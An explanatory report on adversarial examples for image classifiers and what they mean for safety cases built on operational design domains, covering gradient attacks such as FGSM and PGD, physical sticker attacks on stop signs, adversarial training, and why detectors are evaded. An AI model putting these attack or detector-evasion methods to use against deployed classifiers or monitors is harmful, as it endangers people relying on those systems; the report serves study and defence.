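# Adversarial and natural adversarial examples inside a learned model's input domain

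## What it means for an input to be inside a model's domain

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered by search so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while the correct answer stays the same. Well-known cases include photographs with changes too small for people to see and a stop sign with a few stickers on it. A natural adversarial example is a real, unaltered input, usually a photograph, that people find clear and that researchers selected because a model gets it wrong. The test set ImageNet-A consists of such photographs.

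Many adversarial and natural adversarial examples break no rule about what the model may receive, which makes it harder to argue that a system is safe. Such arguments rely on the claim that the makers designed the system for certain conditions, tested it in those conditions, and will use it only there. How much assurance this gives about the outputs depends first on what it means for an input to be inside the domain.

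### The classifier and the argument for its safety

Most of the models in question are classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label f(x) from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 50". A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit a collection of labelled examples, and the developers hope that the fit extends to inputs the model has never received. A brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University says that a model trained on ImageNet, a dataset of millions of images, is useful only if it also works on real-life images outside the dataset. The brief adds that people cannot always guess which inputs will be meaningfully different for the model.

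An input specification is a written statement of which inputs a model is meant to handle, by format, operating conditions or data distribution. It belongs in the safety case, the document in which developers argue that a system is acceptably safe. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adopt a common definition in which a safety case always concerns a given application in a given operating environment. They therefore prescribe a top claim that a machine-learning component meets its safety requirements in the environment the developers have defined. In a 2026 paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly describes assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection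 for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside the declared conditions.

The argument is that because we tested the system on this domain and will use it only there, the test results carry over. Records can support the claim about testing, and monitoring can support the claim about use, though Hodge and colleagues warn that knowing when a system has left its domain is not simple. The inference that the results carry over is harder to support. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, consider it difficult to extrapolate from a test set to a whole operational domain, because the test set may be biased or imbalanced and may contain few of the situations in which an error would do harm.

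### One road sign, three domains

Suppose a carmaker builds a model that reads road signs in Germany. It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three 8-bit colour values per pixel.

A valid input has the right format and value ranges, whatever it shows. Here that means any list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 whole numbers between 0 and 255, so photographs of a stop sign and a kitchen both qualify. Software can check validity perfectly, but the check excludes almost none of the inputs that matter.

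The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of declared conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as road type, weather and speed. According to NIST's *Operating Envelope Specification supports automated driving safety measurement*, the idea came from the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, and industry and government now broadly accept it. The definition in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. For the sign reader, the ODD might be paved public roads in Germany, by day, in dry weather or rain, at up to 50 km/h. This ODD includes a faded stop sign with ivy across one corner on such a road at noon.

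An in-distribution input is one that the process which produced the training data could itself have produced with non-negligible probability. If the carmaker's camera car spent one summer in three well-kept towns, the faded sign with ivy is probably not in-distribution, although it is inside the ODD. (The probability has to attach to a kind of image here. Any one exact list of 150,528 values is next to impossible, including those in the training set.)

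These domains differ enormously in size. Each of the 150,528 values has 256 settings, which gives 256^150,528, or more than 10^362,000, valid images. A billion cameras taking thirty pictures a second for a century would produce fewer than 10^20. Nearly all valid images look like coloured static, but the number that look like road signs is also vast. Keeping or flipping the last binary digit of each value in a single photograph of the stop sign changes each value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The possible combinations give more than 10^45,000 images, all of which look like the same photograph.

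An ODD does not distinguish between these images, because it restricts the scene in front of the camera and places few restrictions on pixels. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes an ODD as having two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, such as a car's speed. The ontology states how parameters constrain one another, such as how a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. The paper defines a scene as one set of parameter values together with the data from all the sensors, so a great many images can share the same parameter values. Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign example gives the basic ODD as all weather conditions, lighting and size, but they note that a realistic one would have to include factors such as the sign's age and condition. Without those factors, an ODD does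 not specify whether a dirty sign, or one with something stuck to it, is inside the domain.

The ODD and the training distribution are also not simply nested one inside the other. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it for lack of data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how the developers set up the training, rather than because of the data. Hodge and colleagues count this last case as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. That usage suits their purpose, which is to find places where the model needs watching. But if a failure to learn is enough to make an input out-of-distribution, then "the model is reliable on in-distribution inputs" comes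 close to being true by definition. Defining the distribution by the process that produced the data keeps the claim open to refutation. Sahu and Carlan list "out of distribution but within the ODD" as a class of defect that testers should look for, so it does not excuse the developer.

### What can turn up inside an ODD

Aviation engineers have developed more precise terms for this, but they use "ODD" more narrowly than carmakers do. Carmakers use it for the operating conditions of the whole system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that EASA calls those conditions the operational domain and keeps "ODD" for the more detailed conditions of the component that contains the model. The aviation categories below concern the ODD in this narrower sense.

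In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues sort the data that a model can encounter in operation into categories. Their example is a model for the takeoff phase whose operational design domain (ODD) has two parameters: airspeed between Mach 0 and Mach 0.4, and altitude between sea level and 15,000 feet. Data from five of the categories can occur inside this ODD.

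| Category | What it is | Takeoff example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | A point in the interior that fits the model's requirements | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its permitted limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | A point at a corner of the permitted region, and part of the intended function | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Inlier | A point that is inside only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, which a scaling error turns into 2,000 ft |
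| Novelty | A point that is inside only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Outliers, the remaining category, lie outside the ODD, though some of them should be inside it. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the designers meant to include such aircraft, they set the limit wrong and would discover the error in service.

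Novelty is the category that matters most here. The two-parameter ODD ignores air temperature, but the same true airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number in warmer air. Because the model receives only speed and altitude, it gives the wrong response at Mach 0.3, one that would suit Mach 0.225, even though every listed condition holds. Kaakai and colleagues add that a monitor may be unable to catch such a point in operation, because if the engineers could detect the relevant feature at run time, they would already have made it a parameter. A monitor on the outputs may still help when the wrong response falls outside a permitted range.

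In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine-learning applications, EASA asks applicants to consider the same categories when they define an ODD, and expects subject-matter experts to review whether the parameters are correct and complete. For cameras, the agency suggests additional parameters such as brightness, contrast and blur. It concedes that some parameters, especially in computer vision, will need a "semantic approach", meaning a definition by what the image shows, such as a partly hidden stop sign, rather than by numerical ranges.

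Christensen and colleagues offer another remedy for an incomplete ODD, which is to compute it from recorded operating conditions. Around each recorded point i they place a smooth bump α_i(x), equal to 1 at the point and falling towards 0 with distance. They combine the bumps as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x))(1 − α_2(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)),

and count the condition x as inside the ODD when α(x) reaches a threshold, which they calibrate on held-out records so that it wrongly excludes no more than a stated share. The method captures dependencies between parameters that an expert might miss, and it brings the ODD closer to the distribution of the data. It still works on the parameters somebody chose to record. If nobody logged the temperature, the warm-air problem remains.

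A model may be wrong about an input that met every condition, with no data error to explain the mistake. If the developers could reasonably have listed a further condition that would have excluded the input, the input is novelty and the specification was incomplete. Otherwise, the input is nominal or lies on a permitted boundary, and the fault is in the model. Kaakai and colleagues expect some faults of this kind, since their analysis of nominal data includes underperformance on particular known inputs and in localized regions.

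However, this sorting can be abused, because after any failure one can add a condition that excludes exactly the inputs that failed. A new condition should be accepted only if someone can check it without first knowing that the model is wrong, and only if the system is still useful with that condition in place.

### Average error and worst-case error

A model's average error is the probability that its prediction f(x) differs from the correct label c(x) when x is drawn at random from a stated distribution. Its worst-case error on a set of inputs is 1 if f(x) ≠ c(x) for any input x in the set, and 0 otherwise.

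Ordinary testing estimates the average. Suppose the sign reader makes no errors on 10,000 independent test images. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^10,000. Rates that would make a clean run less likely than 5% are rates one can reject at the 95% level, and the boundary lies where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With n = 10,000, the upper bound is about 3 errors in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works.

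It does need independent draws from the distribution that the system will meet in use. Ten thousand consecutive frames of video amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent images. Hodge and colleagues note that developers often make the "closed-world assumption" that training, testing and operation share one distribution, and that they have little justification for it when systems operate on open roads. EASA requires applicants to keep a separate test set and to state how independent it is of the training data.

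Even when those conditions hold, the bound is compatible with 300 errors in the next million images. It is weaker for any subgroup. If only 100 of the test images show rain and the model gets them all right, the bound for rain is about 3%. Nor does the bound establish that the model will get any particular permitted input right. Suppose the images the model gets wrong have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. A test of 10,000 images would then miss all of them about nine times in ten. Yet there could be more of these images than anyone could count, and some could be near-copies of images the model got right in the test. Random sampling would seldom produce one, but an attacker can search for one and, after finding it, present it every time.

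Researchers usually can't measure worst-case error over a whole ODD because nobody can list all the inputs, so they often take the worst case around each test input and average over the test inputs. They fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated norm (a rule for the size of a change). They then report robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within that budget. Because this figure reflects only the attacks tried, a better attack could lower it but not raise it.

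### Who decides what the right answer is

All of these quantities depend on c(x), whose source varies. For photographs, people nearly always supply it. EASA expects applicants to write and review annotation requirements, which annotators or software then apply to each data point. In a board game such as Go, the rules determine which positions are legal and who has won. For other tasks, engineers specify a property that the output must have. For pedestrian detection, Hawkins and colleagues require that no box the model draws be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Checking this still requires somebody to decide where the pedestrian ends. A property that involves only numerical inputs and outputs, such as one for an aircraft's collision-avoidance network, needs no such judgment, so a computer can check it without labels.

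In the definition of an adversarial example, the phrase "while its correct answer stays the same" depends on this choice. Researchers who alter a photograph slightly normally keep its old label instead of labeling the new version, because they assume that so small a change cannot alter what the picture shows. That assumption is hard to dispute for tiny changes but needs checking for larger ones. An attacker who paints over a whole stop sign, for example, has changed the correct answer and has not caused the model to make an error.

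Labeling natural adversarial examples requires no such assumption, because people can judge the photograph as it is. But if researchers keep only the photographs that a model misclassifies, that model's error rate on the collection is 100% by construction, and a similar model will probably do badly too. Neither error rate estimates how often such photographs occur in ordinary camera use.

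## Photographs changed by amounts people cannot see

Suppose the German sign reader correctly classifies a photograph of a stop sign. Someone with a copy of the model then changes each of the photograph's 150,528 colour values by one or two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. People cannot tell the two images apart, and the changed photograph is still a valid input inside the operational design domain, but the model may now classify it as a speed limit sign.

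### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such images "adversarial examples". They were testing an assumption, unstated in earlier arguments, that a network that classifies an image correctly will also correctly classify every image very close to it.

For an image x with m values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they picked a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

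minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The condition on x + r keeps the result a valid image. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they solved an easier one:

minimize c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l), with x + r still in [0, 1]^m.

The loss is low when the network gives the wrong label l a high probability, and c controls the penalty for larger changes. The attack used L-BFGS, a standard optimization method that uses a function's slope to reduce its value, and searched over c for a small change that still produced the label l. Computing the slope requires the network's parameters, which makes this a white-box attack.

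Their networks ranged from small classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to AlexNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from YouTube images. For every image they tried, they found a version that looked almost the same but that the network got wrong. They show a random selection of photographs that AlexNet classified correctly before the change and as ostriches after it. The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps out of 255.

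The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. For one MNIST network with a test error of 1.64%, an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise nearly twice as large caused no errors. Even when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, about half of the classifications were still correct.

Szegedy and colleagues then tested whether the errors were specific to one network. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images into halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Test images altered so that they always fooled one network also fooled the other 5.9% of the time, while random noise of the same size caused 2.4% errors. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. This transfer of errors between networks makes black-box attacks possible, because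 an attacker who cannot see a model's parameters can train a substitute, alter images to fool it, and use those images against the original model.

They also looked for a guarantee by computing, for each of AlexNet's eight layers, an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch a change in its input. The product of the eight bounds is about 790,000. A small product would have given each image a certified radius, a distance within which the answer provably cannot change, but they point out that a large one proves nothing either way.

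### How thousands of tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable yet close to virtually every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. This describes where the errors are but doesn't explain why they occur. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks make these errors because they are too linear, not because they are too non-linear, as other researchers had suspected.

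Consider a linear model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the input, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Let the attacker change each value by at most ε. This is a budget in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. The attacker does best by raising every value whose weight is positive by ε and lowering every value whose weight is negative by ε, so η = ε sign(w). Each value then pushes the score in the same direction. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the score moves by

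w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|) = εmn.

The largest single change stays at ε however many values there are, but the movement of the score grows in proportion to n.

For the sign reader, n is 150,528. Suppose each weight has magnitude 0.01 and ε is 1/255, so that no colour value moves by more than one step. The aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each value, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015.

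Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds that the image shows a stop sign. A model that is 99% sure then has a score of about 4.6. The aligned change lowers the score by 5.9 to −1.3, which corresponds to a probability of 21%. The random change leaves the probability at 99%. By a standard bound on sums of coin tosses, the chance that random signs achieve even half of the aligned effect is below 1 in 10^8,000. Testing a model with random noise will therefore never find the aligned change, even though an attacker can compute it in one line.

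### From one gradient step to many

A deep network isn't linear, but an attacker can treat it as linear close to a given image. Let J(x) be the loss for the correct label, which is high when the model does badly, and let g be its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to the input values. For a small change η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_nη_n.

No term can exceed ε|g_i|, and each term reaches that limit when η_i = ε sign(g_i). This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

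x_adv = x + ε sign(g).

One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, so the attack takes about as much computation as a single training step. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range. The network misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changes of this size are plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On ImageNet photographs, a step of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of the GoogLeNet network.

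The success of such a crude method was their main evidence for the linear account. Later results count against a strict version of it. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) quotes ImageNet error rates of 63–69% for FGSM at budgets from 2 to 32. If the network were close to linear over that distance, a budget sixteen times larger should raise the error rate far more. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests linearity more directly. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each. In the tests, the original image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the networks were significantly more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The strict claim that one linear function covers both images is therefore false. Many small contributions with matching signs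 can still add up to a large change, because this requires only a gradient that points roughly the right way.

If the slope changes along the way, the attacker should recompute it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does so. It starts from a random change δ within the budget and repeats

δ ← proj(δ + α sign(g)),

where g is the gradient at the current altered image, α is a small step, and proj cuts any entry that exceeds the budget back to the limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 during training. A colour value that starts 3 steps above its original and keeps rising goes to 5, then 7, and then stops at 8.

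### Training against the attack

The most successful defence so far puts the attack inside the training. Ordinary training picks the parameters θ that minimize the average loss on labelled examples (x, y). Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD to approximate the inner maximum and then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that ten attack steps make a round of training take nine times as much computation.

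Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training, using images altered with FGSM. Their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on images with random noise of the same size instead, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, which shows why it matters to search for changes that cause errors. They also noted that the method copies each label from the nearby original, so it relies on the change being too small to alter the right answer.

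### Defences that only hid the slope

Many other defences looked strong at first because they disabled the attack without correcting the errors. Suppose a program rounds every colour value coarsely before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM and PGD cannot use it. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network still misclassifies some altered images, and an attacker can find them by substituting a smooth function for the rounding or by attacking another model and relying on transfer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

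Researchers responded by standardizing the test. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and according to *RobustBench* it improved on almost all of the robustness evaluations in the original publications. Some of the corrections were large. RobustBench's late-2020 leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, covers CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, at a budget of 8/255. An ordinary network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.00% under attack. Three published defences scored 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00% under attack, while the network from the 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues that established PGD-based training scored 44.04%.

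A developer who reports high robust accuracy under PGD alone may therefore only have shown that PGD failed.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary models. The table gives the most robust model for each of three datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
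|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, the most robust model on the leaderboard misclassifies about 21% of ordinary test photographs, and AutoAttack can make it misclassify roughly another 17% without changing any colour value by more than four steps. Comparing it with the best ordinary model somewhat exaggerates how much accuracy robust models lose, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel matched each robust model to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

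All three records come from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*. They added an operation to networks that others had already trained adversarially. It suppresses small variations of each internal feature around its mean, which contribute little to ordinary accuracy but account for much of the attack's effect. The operation raised the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboards dates from 2024, so the leaderboards may lag behind the research. For example, *NADD* (2026) claims a new ImageNet record for a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classification. That claim comes from the defence's own developers, and the history of gradient masking is a good reason to wait until outsiders have attacked it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports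 gains from adding the internal representations of such image-generating models to adversarial training as an extra training signal.

All of these figures depend on the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a smaller CIFAR-10 network with PGD-based training had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. No operating condition limits an attacker to 8/255. Researchers chose that number because changes of that size seemed well below what could alter the label.

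More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap with human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use for AI.

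### Models that read both images and text

CLIP might be expected to do better because it learned from a much wider training set, with more than 400 million pairs of images and captions. It turns images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and classifies an image by finding the label whose embedding is most similar to the image's. It can do this with sets of labels it wasn't specifically trained on.

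Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that CLIP is still highly vulnerable to adversarial images. They give 1/255 as a typical budget for attacks on it, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. Developers can continue CLIP's training on adversarial images, but Xing and colleagues point out that doing this with labelled ImageNet photographs, as is usual, noticeably weakens CLIP on other tasks. They instead used a million image–caption pairs from the web and kept CLIP's original training objective. In their own tests on 14 datasets, this beat the earlier methods.

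The weakness matters beyond CLIP because other systems use it as a component. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, note that attackers can compute a change against CLIP and transfer it to image generators or to language models that accept pictures. One existing remedy trains a new image encoder g so that its embedding of the altered image stays close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image:

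min over g of Σ max over ‖δ_i‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖g_CLIP(x_i) − g(x_i + δ_i)‖².

A developer can then swap the new encoder into a larger system without retraining the rest. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied the same idea to CLIP's text encoder. Accuracy rose from 44.5% to 63.3% on a news-classification task where the attacker could change one character. Only systems with robust encoders for both images and text resisted attacks on both.

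It is also harder to assume with text that the right answer has stayed the same, because changing one letter can turn one English word into another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study in which 56.5% of attacks that replaced whole words or word fragments altered the meaning of the sentence. They therefore worked with single characters, and in parts of their training and testing they barred changes that created new English words.

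### What the changes exploit

The linear account explains how a small change can shift a score by a large amount, but it explains less well why the same change should fool a network trained on different images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for an explanation in the data.

They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y·φ(x)] > 0, meaning that it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still agrees when an attacker changes each image for the worst:

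E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·φ(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this condition. An example might be a faint texture that tends to appear in photographs of dogs. A network trained only for accuracy tends to use such a feature because it does predict the label.

To test the idea, they took CIFAR-10 training images, chose a target class for each, and made a small adversarial change that led a trained network to choose that class. Then they relabelled each image with its target class. A dog changed so that the network chose "cat" went into the new training set as a cat, although people would still see a dog. They trained a fresh network on only these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. It classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

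In a harder version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled a frog. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then label real dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The new network still scored about 44%, so the tiny changes must have carried information about the target class that holds for real photographs. This also explains transfer, because networks that learn from the same kind of data can learn the same non-robust features.

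The main rival account places the fault in how networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples or even the primary one. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units, by giving the features directions that overlap. Suppose a layer represents features of strength a₁, …, a_N along directions v₁, …, v_N, each of length 1. The network reads off feature j as

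a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i·v_j).

The sum is interference from the other features. If there are more features than units, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so some overlaps v_i·v_j are not zero. An attacker who changes every other feature by ε, choosing the signs so that the effects add up, moves the reading by ε times the sum of the absolute overlaps. With 10,000 random directions in a layer of 1,000 units, the average absolute overlap is about 0.025, so changes of 0.01 add up to about 2.5. Small changes therefore accumulate inside the network just as they do in the linear model.

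Gorton and Lewis found that in small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to robustness, using synthetic models and public datasets. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Gorton and Lewis report only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. This is weaker evidence that superposition affects robustness, because a network that has learned to ignore non-robust features has fewer features to store and might show less superposition for that reason alone.

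The relabelling experiment is the harder result to explain by superposition. If the changes exploited only accidental overlaps inside one network, a new network should not have learned anything from them that helps with real photographs. Superposition could still explain the result if networks trained on similar data pack their features in similar ways. The two accounts can also both be true, with interference amplifying some changes and non-robust features explaining others. Gorton and Lewis themselves say there is no consensus on the mechanism.

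The accounts suggest different fixes. If non-robust features are the cause, a specification that requires high average accuracy on a distribution rewards the behaviour that attackers exploit, so the developer has to add robustness as a separate requirement. If superposition is the cause, a network with more room for its features might avoid the weakness without discarding any useful information.

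### Whether a monitor could turn these images away

A defender of the safety argument can object that such images were never in the domain, because no camera would produce them. The objection is largely correct under this report's definition of an in-distribution input. Cameras do add noise, but in the linear example random noise had less than a 1 in 10^8,000 chance of lining up even halfway with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also describe adversarial examples as unlikely to occur naturally. A tighter specification could therefore exclude them by requiring that the model receive images only as the camera recorded them.

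That condition is hard to check by looking at the image. Researchers have proposed many detectors, some of which look for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the network's internal activations. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of them against attackers who knew how the detector worked, and got past all ten. In the basic method, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss and searches for a change that both produces the wrong label and passes the detector.

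*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows that a detector and classifier that together handle changes of up to ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes of up to ε/2. The original pair accepts a clean image x and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels any image within ε of x. If an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to give x′, the new classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the original classifier's label for it. The search always succeeds because x itself is within ε/2 of x′. Any image it finds is within ε of x, so the label is correct.

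The search would take far too long to run in practice, so this does not prove that good detectors are impossible. But it helps in judging claims about them, because anyone who claims a robust detector is in effect claiming a robust classifier too. A detector that handled 95% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 8/255, where the best on the leaderboard has 75.28%.

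The better option for a developer is to enforce the condition elsewhere in the system. In a car, engineers can secure the connection between the camera and the computer so that nobody can alter the image on the way. The specification then excludes these inputs for a reason that someone can check without examining pixels. This does not protect services that accept pictures from strangers, such as a filter for uploaded images, because there the attacker legitimately supplies every colour value. It also does not protect against changes to the sign itself.

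### Whether the same changes sway people

Some answers counted as errors in the robustness figures are not errors if the changes sway people too. Bartoldson and colleagues summarize earlier experiments on whether such changes affect people. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that images designed to fool ordinary networks could mislead people, but only when viewers had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small changes designed to fool adversarially trained networks misled people much more easily, even when viewers had extra time.

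Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark's altered images were still valid. Their best CIFAR-10 network got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions of these images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and a majority of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had made the image look like an object of another class. Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to where the fitted curves level off. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

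A panel of three colleagues is small, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a change of 8/255 can hide more in them than in a large photograph. Still, the result means that nobody should expect 100% accuracy on this benchmark. The network also remains well short of people, who could still recognize most of the images it got wrong.

A network that resists small changes to an image may still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that one of a pair of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently chose, say, "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. Each classifier matched their choices about half the time (48.6–51.3%), while the majority view of other participants predicted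 them 85.0–86.8% of the time. The design makes the classifiers' average one half, because when two classifiers disagree over two labels, a person's choice must match exactly one of them. The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

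## The stop sign with stickers

A secure connection between a car's camera and its computer protects an image only after the camera has taken it. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign changes what every passing camera records without touching any of the cars. The resulting images are genuine photographs of a real sign, so a rule against tampering with images does not exclude them.

In exchange, the attacker gives up a good deal of control. Stickers have to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. They cannot cover the background, their colours must be printable, and they must be large enough for a camera to record, so they cannot be invisible. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues developed a method for these conditions, called Robust Physical Perturbations, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017).

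### How the attacker computes the stickers

The method adapts the gradient-based search that produces invisible changes. As before, the attacker looks for a small change, here written δ, that leads the classifier f to a chosen wrong label, y*. Eykholt and colleagues choose δ to

minimize λ‖M·δ‖_p + NPS + E[ J(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y*) ].

The first term, weighted by λ, penalizes large changes, and the loss J is low when f gives y* a high score. E is an average over viewing conditions, and each x_i is a different picture of the same sign. Some are photographs the team took at various distances, at various angles and in different light. Others are such photographs after a program has cropped, brightened or distorted them. T_i turns and shrinks the stickers to match the sign in picture i, so that they stay in the same place on it. A pattern that produces "Speed Limit 45" from ten feet away but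 not from forty has a higher average loss, so the search moves towards patterns that work across the whole sample.

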